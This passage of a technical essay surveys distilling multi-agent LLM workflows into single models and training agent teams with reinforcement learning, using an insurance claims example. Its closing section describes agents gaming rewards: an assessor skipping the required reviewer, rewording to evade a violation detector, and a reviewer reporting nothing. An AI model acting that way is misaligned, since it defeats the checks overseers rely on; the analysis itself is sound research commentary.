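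The retraining cycle is short partly because it uses little data and few tests. Its 1,600 conversations are fewer than the 2,381 paths in the insurance flowchart and well below the 2,700 conversations on which the team trained its insurance model. The 50 test scenarios can cover only about 2 per cent of those paths. If a retrained model mishandled one conversation in 50, the test would miss the fault 36 per cent of the time. Retraining also rebuilds the model's handling of steps that nobody meant to change, so the developer ought to retest those too. A developer who keeps the flowchart in the prompt can instead edit the text, and the next conversation will follow the new version.

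### Why small adapters fell short

LoRA should let compiling use even fewer resources, since each procedure would need only a small adapter. Dennis and colleagues tried this on the same three flowcharts, and LoRA scored below full fine-tuning on all of them. On travel, task success was 2.50 at rank 16, 2.54 at rank 32, 2.44 at rank 64 and 2.10 at rank 128, against 4.11 for full fine-tuning. On insurance, rank 128 also scored 2.10, against 4.47. The gap on Zoom was much smaller, at 4.14 against 4.50. With GPT-4.1 as judge, full fine-tuning still scored higher on all three, but by less, for example 4.17 against 3.33 on insurance.

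On travel, the LoRA models brought at least 95.5 per cent of conversations to some ending. But they could converse fluently without handling the customer's case well, so the completion rate alone would have made them look almost perfect.

The proposed explanation concerns the shape of the change that training makes. The team took the fully fine-tuned weights and subtracted the original ones, which gives an update ΔW for each matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple matrices of rank 1, which one can order by their sizes σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and so on. An add-on of rank r has room for only r of them. The largest share of the update it could reproduce is therefore

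share(r) = (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … )

where the lower sum runs over all the pieces. At rank 128 this share averaged 42.5 per cent for travel, 50.8 per cent for Zoom and 43.0 per cent for insurance. Most of the shortfall was in the layers that process each token's internal representation after the model has gathered information from the surrounding text. Giving those layers a higher rank and others a lower one might help, but the team did not test this.

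The formula shows that a small add-on cannot copy this particular update. Full fine-tuning can spread its changes over every matrix, including changes that don't affect behaviour, so a different low-rank update might produce the same conversations. Dennis and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the result rules out a better training recipe as a remedy.

The training set-up also leaves room for doubt. The team used a single learning rate for LoRA, ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. For the fully fine-tuned models, it picked the version with the lowest loss on conversations held back from training. The LoRA runs on travel are listed at 20 epochs (passes through the data), but the loss at rank 32 was lowest after the third epoch and rose from there. If the tested adapters came from the end of those runs, overtraining could explain part of their poor scores, and perhaps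 why the largest adapter did worst.

At its best, the rank-32 LoRA adapter predicted the held-out conversations better than the fully fine-tuned model did, with a loss of 0.81 per token against 0.89. Most tokens in a support conversation are ordinary phrasing, and few depend on whether the file is complete, so a model can improve on the phrasing and still choose the wrong branch. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a procedure, whether or not it was trained with LoRA. The team nevertheless used loss to choose which fully fine-tuned model to deploy.

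### A workflow that depends on tools

The travel, Zoom and insurance procedures consist only of conversation, and the customers were simulated. A workflow is harder to train into a model when its steps depend on outside tools. *SolAgent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-agent system that writes smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. One agent writes the code, and the other revises it after the testing tool Forge has tried to compile and run it and the scanner Slither has checked it for security flaws. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system passed 64.39 per cent of 1,188 tests, compared with 25.59 per cent for Claude alone.

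Chen and colleagues then kept the trajectories that ended in working, secure contracts and fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-8B on them, to train it to write a correct contract in one go. On held-out contracts, the share of tests passed rose from 0.33 to 1.31 per cent. They describe this as a fourfold improvement that matches a model four times larger. The percentages are consistent with the model passing one of about 305 tests before training and four after.

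The training data may be part of the problem. To save memory, the team cut every example to 4,000 tokens, though more than two thirds of the examples in the smaller of its two datasets were over 8,000 tokens long. But the original system's results suggest a deeper obstacle. Without feedback from Forge, its two agents passed only 26.18 per cent of the tests, hardly more than Claude alone, so nearly all the benefit of the workflow came from running the code and reading the errors. The distilled model writes its contract without running anything, so although it can learn from training what past corrections looked like, it gets no feedback on the errors Forge would find in the new contract.

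## Training one model on the discussions of several agents

In a discussion among agents, each agent's next message depends on what the others have just written, so there is no compiled flowchart that fixes the possible steps before training starts. Developers can still record many discussions and fine-tune one model on them, so that it learns to raise and answer objections to its own work. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in 120 experiments.

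### From a debate to training data

In AgentArk, five agents running on the same model debate a problem, such as a school mathematics question or a medical exam question. Each agent first writes a solution alone. Then, in up to two more rounds, each reads the others' latest solutions, looks for mistakes and revises its own.

Another model then compares the final answers with the known correct one, and only agents that ended with the correct answer contribute training data. Luo and colleagues prefer corrective trajectories, in which an agent makes a mistake, reads a criticism and recovers. For example, an assessor in the claims office might propose £4,200, hear from a colleague that a £250 excess applies, and lower the proposal to £3,950. The finished collection contains about 342,000 questions and two million solutions.

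The simplest way to train a student on this collection is to have it imitate a successful agent's reasoning. If x is the problem, r the reasoning and y* the correct answer, the loss is

L = − [ Σₜ log P(rₜ | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) + log P(y* | x, r) ]

The loss falls as the student gives more probability to each token of the reasoning. It also falls as the student becomes more likely to draw the correct answer from that reasoning.

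The student can also imitate several solutions to the same problem. A large model picks up to three that reach the correct answer by different routes, and the loss averages over them:

L = − (1/k) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, rᵢ, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here k is the number of solutions, rᵢ is the reasoning in solution i, and yₜ is a token of the text the student must produce. Dividing by k stops a problem with three solutions from counting three times as much as a problem with one.

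The most elaborate method uses reinforcement learning and needs a scoring model that rates each step of a solution. The scoring model learns by comparing a step that fits the debate's consensus, r⁺, with steps from other agents' solutions, r⁻:

L = − Σₜ log [ exp(s(rₜ⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(rₜ⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(r⁻)/τ) ) ]

The score s lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller τ makes the loss more sensitive to differences between scores. With τ = 0.1 and a single rival step, scores of 0.8 for the good step and 0.3 for the rival give a loss of about 0.007. If both steps score 0.5, the loss is 0.69. The student then writes several solutions to each problem, and GRPO makes the highly rated ones more likely. For an 8B student, this takes about 20 hours on eight H100 processors, while the imitation methods take six to eight hours on one.

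### Large gains for one student, small ones for the rest

The students had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Luo and colleagues report that they scored an average of 4.8 per cent higher than the same models without this training, but slightly lower than a full debate. The gain averaged 4 to 6 per cent on tests from the training domain and 1 to 3 per cent on other tests.

The results behind these averages differ widely between students. The table shows changes in percentage points when the debaters ran on Qwen3-32B, averaged over four training sets. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems and MedMCQA contains medical exam questions.

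| Student | Test | Accuracy before | Imitating reasoning | Several solutions | Scored steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 88.2 | −1.8 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| | MedMCQA | 59.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 | +1.8 |
| Llama3-8B | GSM8K | 75.3 | +0.4 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| | MedMCQA | 56.9 | +2.7 | +0.6 | +3.9 |
| Gemma-7B | GSM8K | 51.1 | +9.6 | +14.3 | +12.0 |
| | MedMCQA | 49.3 | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K | 69.1 | −0.7 | +1.7 | +1.0 |
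| | MedMCQA | 42.3 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 41.9 | −0.8 | +4.2 | +0.7 |
| | MedMCQA | 32.2 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +1.4 |

The mean gain in the table is about 2 points, roughly 4 per cent of the starting accuracy, so the reported 4.8 per cent is probably also relative. Gemma-7B accounts for more than four fifths of the total gain on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B got worse on both tests with either imitation method. Scored steps raised its GSM8K result by 0.8 points, about 11 of the 1,319 questions, which could easily be chance.

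Qwen3-8B may have had little left to learn about checking its own work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found that Qwen3 models check themselves unprompted in 96 per cent of their outputs, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

The gains also have two possible causes, the discussion and the larger model, because the student learns from both at once. When Qwen3-8B was both debater and student, which removes the difference in size, scored steps raised accuracy by only about 0.25 points on GSM8K and 0.1 on MedMCQA. Most of what Qwen3-8B learned from the Qwen3-32B debates therefore probably came from the stronger model. More varied debaters did not obviously help either. When five different models debated, Gemma-7B gained only 1.9 to 2.7 points on GSM8K.

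In Luo and colleagues' experiments, replacing a 0.6B scoring model with an 8B one changed average accuracy by at most 0.14 points. This doesn't support their conclusion that the size of the scoring model matters more than the size of the student.

A separate model rated how well the students' solutions checked their intermediate steps, and training with scored steps raised the rating from 2.41 to 4.07. But accuracy rose by only a point or two for most students, so a model can learn to check its steps without catching many more errors.

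The robustness test was narrow. Luo and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B students the questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and measured how many words and phrases their answers shared with reference answers. One such measure, BLEU, rose from 0.60 to 0.66 with scored steps, but an answer can share most of its words with the reference and still be false. The test included no hostile prompts, conflicting instructions or temptations to break a rule, so it gives no evidence about whether a student would keep to a role under pressure. Luo and colleagues warn that students may inherit biased or persuasive but unsound reasoning from their teachers.

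### Agents as visible turns

An AgentArk student learns to write a solution as a single agent. *Chain-of-Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) instead trains one model to play several agents, one at a time, and mark each agent's turn with a tag. Some of these agents plan, reflect or verify, while others search the web, read pages or run code.

The training data come from OAgents, a multi-agent system for web research. The researchers discard runs with wrong answers or fewer than five steps, and give extra weight to runs in which the checking agent first rates an answer as doubtful and a later attempt succeeds. They then train the student model on the remaining runs with supervised fine-tuning. The loss excludes tokens produced by tools, so the student learns when to search without learning to make up search results. After that, they train the student with reinforcement learning on new questions.

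The main test was GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools. Qwen2.5-32B answered 6.8 per cent of the questions correctly without tools or extra training, 50.5 per cent after fine-tuning and 55.3 per cent after reinforcement learning. Its teacher, OAgents running on the commercial model GPT-4.1, answered 58.3 per cent correctly, or three more of the 103 questions. *Chain-of-Agents* reports 84.6 per cent lower token use than a traditional multi-agent system, but this comparison covers only ten questions.

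When each agent's turns are visible, whoever runs the model can see in the log where verification began, and software can inspect each tool call before carrying it out. The verifier is still not independent, because the same weights produce every agent's turns and it can read everything the other agents wrote.

### How a student can beat its teacher

In *Internalizing Multi-Agent Reasoning for Accurate and Efficient LLM-based Recommendation*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that a single student model, STAR, did better than MARS, the team of agents it learned from. MARS recommends products. A planner divides up the work, several agents study the customer's tastes, a reflector checks their findings, and another agent ranks 20 products, including the one the customer actually chose next. MARS runs on DeepSeek-V3, a large open model. STAR is a Qwen3-8B model trained on MARS's tagged trajectories.

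STAR beat MARS in all 15 test settings, by 8.7 to 39.5 per cent, and took 89 seconds per recommendation instead of 461. The score averages how often the chosen product came first, in the top three and in the top five, so a random order would score 15. On Amazon data with full purchase histories, STAR scored 79.0 and MARS 68.4. The 39.5 per cent gain is the least meaningful because it comes from a Yelp test in which both models did worse than chance, with STAR scoring 11.3 and MARS 8.1.

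Wu and colleagues say STAR outperformed MARS because it imitated only trajectories in which MARS had ranked the right product first, and because a single model avoids the errors that spread when one agent passes a faulty finding to the next. After this imitation stage, GRPO rewarded STAR for using the required sections and for ranking the right product high, with 1 point for first place, 2/3 for the top three and 1/3 for the top five. On Goodreads, a book site, MARS averaged 66.2, while STAR averaged 75.5 after imitation alone and 78.4 after GRPO, so most of its lead came before reinforcement learning.

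STAR's training also used customers' real choices, in both the filter and the reward, while MARS had no such training. Without tools, STAR still averaged 72.8 on Goodreads, compared with 61.6 for MARS, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that STAR had learned purchasing patterns. Because the comparison is between a small model trained for the task and a large one that wasn't, it can't show that one model reasons better than several.

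Even without a filter, a student can surpass its teachers by averaging out their errors. *Transcendence* (2024) showed this with models trained on the games of chess players below a certain level. Suppose that 60 per cent of assessors in the training data apply an exclusion correctly, while 25 and 15 per cent make two different mistakes. A student that learned these probabilities exactly would be right 60 per cent of the time. Developers can make it favour likely outputs by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the correct choice to 81 per cent. Close to zero, the model almost always makes the most common choice, like a majority vote.

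This works only if the agents make different mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states the condition as uncorrelated errors among the experts. If five copies of one model all overlook the same exclusion, the majority answer is wrong and the student model learns to give it confidently. Filtering on final answers can remove such cases, but only where someone already knows the correct answer.

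Copying more of a team's method isn't always better. In *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a single agent instructions from a multi-agent pipeline for estimating causes from data. On the same tasks, its score rose by 19.6 points on a metric for the choice of method and fell by 10.3 points on a metric for numerical error. They put the instructions in a prompt, but a developer who trains on a team's trajectories must also choose what to copy.

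### The loss of an independent checker

The main objection to merging a team into one model is that no one else checks its work. In the claims office, the reviewer may know of a fraud warning that the assessor hasn't seen. It may also run on a different model and make different mistakes, and it has the authority to send a proposal back. A single model reviewing its own proposal knows only what it knew when writing it, and it can overrule its own objections.

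The best evidence on shared mistakes comes from Lu and colleagues, who had 37 models solve and check problems from nine benchmarks. They measured the value of a checker as

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose an assessor makes a proposal on each of 100 claims and gets 70 right. A lenient reviewer accepts all 70 correct proposals and 27 of the 30 wrong ones, so about 72 per cent of the accepted proposals are correct, up from 70 per cent without review. A stricter reviewer that accepts 65 correct and 6 wrong proposals raises the share to about 92 per cent.

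In the experiments, models gained least from checking their own answers and most when a model from another family checked them. The more similar the solver and checker were, the smaller the gain. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of them, so a different model could often expose errors that asking Qwen2.5-14B again would not.

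A second model has to be good at the task as well as different from the first. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two reviews by Claude found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4's skill rather than its difference from Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

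Having the same model review its work in a new session seems to help less than expected. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models failed to correct 64.5 per cent of errors in their own output that they could correct when someone else appeared to have made them. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), an earlier paper by Song, therefore recommended reviewing work in a new session without the conversation that produced it. After a later audit removed one unreliable run, the advantage of a new session was only 1.5 points and no longer significant.

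### Were the agents ever independent?

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) points out that in most multi-agent systems all the agents run on one model and differ only in their prompts, tools and place in the workflow. Replacing many of these teams with a single agent therefore doesn't remove an independent checker, because they never had one. The paper also gives a short proof that a single conversation can reproduce such a team exactly. At each step, the software gives the model the prompt of the agent whose turn it is and everything written so far. The model receives the same text as it would in the team, so it produces the same distribution of replies. The proof assumes that tools behave predictably and that the choice of the next agent depends only on the visible history.

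In experiments with GPT-4o-mini, one conversation mostly performed as well as a team of separate agents. For one automatically designed workflow, one conversation solved 54.1 per cent of a set of hard mathematics problems, and separate agents solved 53.4 per cent. For another workflow, the score on questions that combine several facts fell from 72.1 with separate agents to 68.4 with one conversation.

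Reasoning models may hold such discussions without being assigned roles. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) finds exchanges between different perspectives within the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Training on corrections can strengthen this ability. When Wu and colleagues left the reflector's work out of STAR's training data, STAR's average on Goodreads fell from 78.4 to 71.9. When they removed the reflector from the team itself, the average fell by only 3.8 points. *Self-Correction Bench* links the blind spot to training data with few examples of error correction, which would also explain why the reflector's examples were so useful.

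The reply is convincing for AgentArk's usual debates, in which five copies of one model see the same problem and none can overrule the others. Merging the copies still loses the variety of answers that five separate attempts can produce. Li, who also co-wrote *AgentArk*, lists debate among the arrangements that one prompted model cannot reproduce exactly, but says a writer and a critic with a shared history can be merged. The two positions are compatible because AgentArk is meant to produce correct answers and doesn't need to reproduce every answer the team might give.

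The reply doesn't apply to a reviewer that runs on another model or works from private information, because the proof excludes both. It also doesn't account for the reviewer's authority. When one model plays every agent from separate prompts, the software still calls the reviewer at the right moment and can withhold payment until the reviewer approves. After distillation, the model itself decides whether to write a review and whether to follow it. STAR's format reward, for instance, requires a section marked as reflection but doesn't test whether the reflection identifies any problems.

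An insurer can keep an independent check without keeping the whole team. It could merge intake and assessment into one model and have a capable model from another family do the review. The reviewer would receive the claim file and the proposed sum but not the assessor's reasoning. The insurer could also train the assessor and reviewer as separate roles, an approach that Zeng and colleagues study.

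## Rewarding several roles for one shared result

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains a team of agents without merging them into one model. The insurer can keep its intake agent, assessor and reviewer as separate roles, have them handle archived claims together, and adjust their weights based on the outcomes. The assessor then trains on objections from the same reviewer it will later work with.

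### From one score to several updates

Training applies the GRPO cycle to the whole workflow. The agents handle the same claim several times, and a program gives each final decision a reward of 1 or 0 and turns the rewards into advantages. An update then makes messages from the better runs more likely.

The update requires a record of who wrote what. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, describe a run as a list of steps, each with the text an agent had in front of it, the message it wrote and the agent's number. If Yₖ is the set of all messages that agent k wrote in a group of runs on one task, the objective for agent k is

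Jₖ = average over tasks of (1/|Yₖ|) Σ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where the sum runs over the messages in Yₖ. The probability ratio ρ, the advantage A and the clipping work as in ordinary GRPO. Training raises Jₖ for every agent.

In plain GRPO, every message in a run has the same advantage A, whichever role wrote it. With five wins in eight runs on the burst-pipe claim, A is again +0.77 in a winning run and −1.29 in a losing one.

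### A wrong voter in a winning run

In one workflow that Zeng and colleagues trained, three voters answer independently and an aggregator selects or combines their answers. Suppose the insurer has three assessors vote on the burst-pipe claim, where the right payment is £3,950 after a £250 excess. Two propose that sum, but the third forgets the excess and proposes £4,200. The aggregator chooses the majority's answer and the run succeeds. The third assessor gets the same +0.77 as the others, so training makes forgetting the excess more likely. Zeng and colleagues call such a message "rewarded but wrong". On mathematics problems, the rewarded messages even included answers cut off by the length limit.

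Over many runs the damage partly averages out, because a wrong vote makes the team more likely to lose. Suppose three assessors decide by majority, each is right 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The team wins 84 per cent of the runs in which a given assessor is right and 36 per cent of those in which it is wrong. The assessor learns from that difference of 48 points, which would be 100 points if a program scored each assessor on its own answer. If the assessors are right 90 per cent of the time, the figures are 99 and 81 per cent, and the difference shrinks to 18 points because the other two usually outvote an assessor that is wrong.

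A more exact approach is to work out what the team would have achieved without each agent. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, adds the agents one at a time, records how much each one changes the result, and averages over every possible order. If a tie counts as half a win, the two correct assessors get a credit of 7/12 each and the third gets −1/6, which add up to the team's reward of 1. This takes a lot of computation because the aggregator must decide again for every subset of voters, and ten voters form 1,023 subsets. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, includes a method that estimates the values from a sample. Amato's *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains another method, which gives the record of a run to a language model that returns a number for each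 agent at each step. This takes less computation, but the accuracy of the credits depends on the model's judgement.

### Early forms

MAPoRL and MARFT, both from 2025, are early forms of this training. They build on PPO rather than GRPO.

MAPoRL trains agents to debate. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL2*, used a verifier model to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. An agent's reward for an answer also depends on what the whole group writes afterwards:

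R = (v + γv₁ + γ²v₂ + …) / (1 + γ + γ² + …)

Here v is the verifier's score for the agent's own answer, v₁ is the average score of all agents one turn later, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If an answer scores 0.2 but the group averages 0.8 in the next turn, which is the last, a discount of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.4. An agent can earn credit for a useful partial idea this way, but it also earns credit for progress the others would have made anyway.

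After this training, small models became more accurate with each turn of debate, while untrained ones did not. Park and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the best 1,280 of 12,800 debates between untrained models, but this lowered accuracy by about 11 points.

In MARFT, agents act one after another. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a sequence of decisions that fits PPO, and each agent has its own LoRA adapter. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two early methods, MAPoRL and MARFT, with its own workflow on the same base models. In mathematics, MAPoRL reached 81.0 per cent and MARFT 78.7 per cent, while the *Stronger-MAS* workflow reached 84.4 per cent in each comparison before any training. One of its agents could run code, so these figures are better evidence about the workflows than about the training methods.

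### Which messages to compare

Later methods mostly build on GRPO and differ in how they decide what counts as better than expected.

Suppose the assessor can call in a damage specialist and does so in four of the eight runs, of which only one wins. Under plain GRPO, the specialist's messages get +0.77 once and −1.29 three times. Training discourages most of what the specialist writes, though it may simply have joined runs that were already going badly. Dr. MAS instead compares each agent's messages with one another:

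A = (R − μₖ) / σₖ

μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for agent k's messages alone. The specialist's mean reward is 0.25, so its message in the winning run gets an advantage of +1.73 and its other three messages get −0.58 each, which makes the four advantages sum to zero.

Feng and colleagues also show why plain GRPO can be unstable. The expected squared size of an agent's update grows roughly with the factor

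(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all runs. If seven of eight runs win and the specialist appears only in the losing one, this factor is 7. Dr. MAS keeps it at 1 as long as the agent's rewards vary. In this extreme case they don't, and the specialist learns nothing from the claim.

In the clearest test, three agents, each with its own copy of Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions using a search engine. With plain GRPO, 28.0 per cent of answers were correct, because the system had learned to stop calling its search agent. Using each agent's own mean raised this to 39.1 per cent, using its own standard deviation raised it to 42.9, and using both, as Dr. MAS does, raised it to 43.8. In the other three search settings, Dr. MAS gained only 1.1 to 2.4 points. Feng and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.2 per cent for search, but this figure is relative,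 and most of it comes from the one setting in which plain GRPO collapsed.

Dr. MAS does not address the mistaken voter. Each voter writes one message in every run, so its own mean and standard deviation equal the overall ones. Feng and colleagues list credit assignment across agents and turns as unsolved.

#### By agent and turn

Messages from the same agent can also be hard to compare. GRPO relies on all attempts answering the same prompt, but by the second turn, each run has a different history. The reviewer may get a careful proposal in one run and a hopeless one in another.

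AT-GRPO, the method in *Stronger-MAS*, solves this by branching. When an agent's turn comes, the program samples four candidate messages from exactly the same situation, scores them at once and computes their advantages within that group of four. It then continues the run from the best one. This takes no more messages than four complete runs, but each message needs a score before the run has ended. Zhao and colleagues combine two scores for agent i:

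rᵢ = α · r_team + r_own,i

In the programming workflow, one agent writes code and another writes tests. The team's score is the share of reference tests that the code passes. The tester's own score is the share of its tests that a known-correct program passes. Similarly, if each voter had its own score, a mistaken voter would no longer score as well as a correct one.

An 8B model in a fixed two-agent workflow solved 30 per cent of Sokoban box-pushing puzzles after training with plain GRPO and 96 per cent after training with AT-GRPO. But on a path-planning task, plain GRPO reached 96 per cent and AT-GRPO reached 93. In both AT-GRPO runs, the two agents shared one set of weights.

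Someone must design the individual scores, and *MAS-OPD* (2026) objects that they depend on rules written for each task. A program can test code against a reference solution, but the insurer would have to judge an intake form before anyone had decided the claim. Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, analyse how many examples such training needs. The hardest part determines the number if each agent's part can earn its reward independently, but the difficulties add up if later parts depend on earlier ones, as in the claims office, where a good assessment depends on a complete form.

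#### One advantage for the whole team

MAGRPO does without individual scores. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for agents that answer at the same time and each see only their own prompt. For every turn t, the method adds up the team's rewards from that turn to the end of the run and subtracts the average of the group:

Aₜ = Rₜ − mean(Rₜ)

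All agents receive this same advantage, which is why Liu and colleagues call it centralised. The sum leaves out rewards from before turn t, so a message gets no credit for what the team had already achieved. Within a turn, however, an agent that voted wrongly still gets as much credit as those that voted correctly.

Liu and colleagues trained two 3B models to write a program together without communicating. One wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main function. On problems chosen because they divide well, the pair passed 40.1 per cent of tests before training and 71.2 per cent after. This is evidence that training helped, but not that this way of assigning credit is better than another.

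#### A varying number of calls

M-GRPO deals with a more practical problem. A lead agent might call a sub-agent twice in one run and seven times in another, which produces batches of different sizes. M-GRPO, as described by Zeng and colleagues, duplicates or drops sub-agent trajectories until each run has a fixed number. With a target of four, it would copy both trajectories in the first run and discard three in the second. Duplication gives the copied trajectories more weight without adding information, and the discarded trajectories may have contained the decisive mistake.

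### Credit for single tokens

Even a correct advantage for a message doesn't show which part of the message was wrong. If the assessor describes the damage accurately but forgets the excess, every token in the message gets the same penalty. The reviewer's objection identifies the mistake, but a reward of 0 doesn't contain that information.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation*, recover it with a method called OPSD4MAS. After a run, an additional model reads up to four messages that followed a given message and extracts short facts, such as corrections and warnings. The program then computes the probability of each token in the original message twice, with and without these facts in the context. The credit for token yₜ is

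δₜ = log P(yₜ | context, facts) − log P(yₜ | context)

If the fact is that a £250 excess applies, adding it to the context might lower the probability that the assessor's model gives the figure "4,200" from 0.6 to 0.1. The figure then gets a credit of ln(0.1/0.6), or −1.79. The description of the floor stays about as likely as before, so its credit is near zero. Training adds this credit to the usual GRPO loss, with a weight that falls over time. The deployed agents need neither the facts nor the additional model.

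The facts pass through two filters. The first ranks them by whether runs that followed them did better than runs that violated them. The second removes one fact at a time, measures how the token probabilities change, and keeps the fact only if its effect agrees with the message's advantage from GRPO.

The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition problems for a solver and a verifier that both started from Qwen3-4B.

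| Training | Correct on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| GRPO with Dr. MAS normalisation | 49.6% |
| The same, plus credit from the raw later messages | 33.2% |
| The same, plus credit from extracted facts | 42.6% |
| The same, with the first filter | 43.0% |
| The same, with both filters | 64.9% |

Credit from later messages made training worse unless both filters were in place. With both, the average gain over Dr. MAS across six mathematics benchmarks was 8.87 points. Two of the three sets in the table have only 30 problems each, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The additional model, which was absent from the training with GRPO alone, may also have contributed some mathematics of its own when it wrote down the facts.

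The second filter limits how OPSD4MAS can correct a mistake in a winning run. In such a run, the assessor's advantage is positive, so the filter keeps facts that make the assessor's message more likely. A note about the forgotten excess makes the message less likely, so the filter would normally discard it. The note can help only when the advantage is negative, usually because the team lost.

*MAS-OPD* also assigns credit by token, but does so by evaluating each token under both the agent's own role and another role. It uses the difference as a "role advantage", which favours text that fits the assigned role better than the other one.

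### Shared and separate policies

Developers must also decide how many sets of weights to train. They can train one shared policy, in which every role uses the same weights with a different prompt, or a separate policy with its own weights for each role. Zhao and colleagues start both setups from the same base model, so the two differ in which messages update which weights.

If the three agents in the claims office write one message each in eight runs, a shared policy learns from all 24 messages. The assessor can benefit from what the reviewer learns about exclusions. But an update that makes the reviewer more suspicious may also make the intake agent less friendly, because the model has only the prompt to determine which behaviour is appropriate. The loss must also balance the roles, since a role with short messages can account for an outsized share of the update.

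Under separate policies, each agent learns only from its own eight messages. The reviewer can become stricter without affecting the other agents, but it doesn't learn from the assessor's messages, and a role that the workflow seldom calls gets little training data. Separately trained agents can become highly specialised. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the trained weights of two agents in a path-planning task, accuracy fell from 96 to 6 per cent. Whether separate or shared policies work better depends on the task. Coding roles tended to do better with separate policies because they have little in common.

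Separate policies also require more computing resources. Zhao and colleagues reserve a group of processors for each model. Feng and colleagues let several models share the same processors and remove idle models from memory. Zeng and colleagues avoid most of the overhead by training a LoRA adapter for each role on top of one frozen model.

Roles can run on models of different sizes. In their search system, Feng and colleagues kept a 7B model as the verifier and used 3B models for the other two roles. Accuracy stayed almost the same, and the estimated cost of running the system fell by 41.8 per cent.

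Giving the insurer's reviewer its own weights isn't enough to make it independent, because both policies may start from the same base model and the shared reward trains them towards the same result.

### What the score leaves out

Suppose the assessor pays out £3,950 without waiting for the reviewer. The sum is right, so the reward is 1, and training makes skipping the review more likely. A score for the final decision doesn't depend on who made or approved it. If the reviewer sometimes rejects correct proposals, skipping the review even raises the average reward.

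The insurer could add a penalty to the reward that Zhao and colleagues use:

rᵢ = α · r_team + r_own,i − λvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the number of protocol violations by agent i, and λ is the penalty for each. The log records which agent called the payment tool, so the program can penalise the assessor alone. If the penalty applied to the whole team, the intake agent would lose reward for a violation it had no part in.

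The expected penalty for a violation has to exceed the gain from it. Suppose skipping the review raises the chance of a correct decision from 60 to 70 per cent, which adds 0.1 to the expected reward per claim when α is 1. If the program detects only one violation in five, the expected penalty is 0.2λ, so λ must be above 0.5. If λ is very high, the assessor may learn to propose nothing and refer every claim to a human.

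GRPO only compares runs with one another, so if the assessor skips the review in all eight runs, every reward and the average fall by λ and the advantages don't change. The penalty therefore can't correct a violation that the model always commits. The assessor must first follow the rule at least occasionally, for example after fine-tuning on properly handled claims. If instead all eight decisions are correct and only one run skips the review, dividing by the standard deviation gives that run an advantage of −2.65 whatever the value of λ.

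Training reduces the violations the program counts, but may not reduce those that occur. If the program searches messages for an unauthorised "approved", the assessor can write "ready to pay" instead. If it requires a message from the reviewer before payment, the assessor can draft the approval and the reviewer can copy it. Something similar happened to Liu and colleagues, who added a bonus to the reward when the main function used the helper function. On problems too simple to divide, the training drifted towards "merely wrapping the auxiliary function" without real cooperation.

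Bonuses can also reward the wrong behaviour from the start. In one experiment, Park and colleagues tried to encourage useful mistakes by giving an agent 2 extra points if its answer was wrong and the majority then moved from a wrong answer to the right one. A correct answer in the same situation received no bonus, and its verifier score could not exceed 1, so a wrong answer could receive a higher total reward.

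It also matters where the violation count comes from. If it comes from the reviewer's reports and the whole team shares the penalty, the reviewer gains by reporting nothing. If the program counts only improper messages, it records no violation when a team never calls the reviewer, so it must count missing steps too. Training can remove a role altogether, as happened with the search team that stopped calling its search agent.

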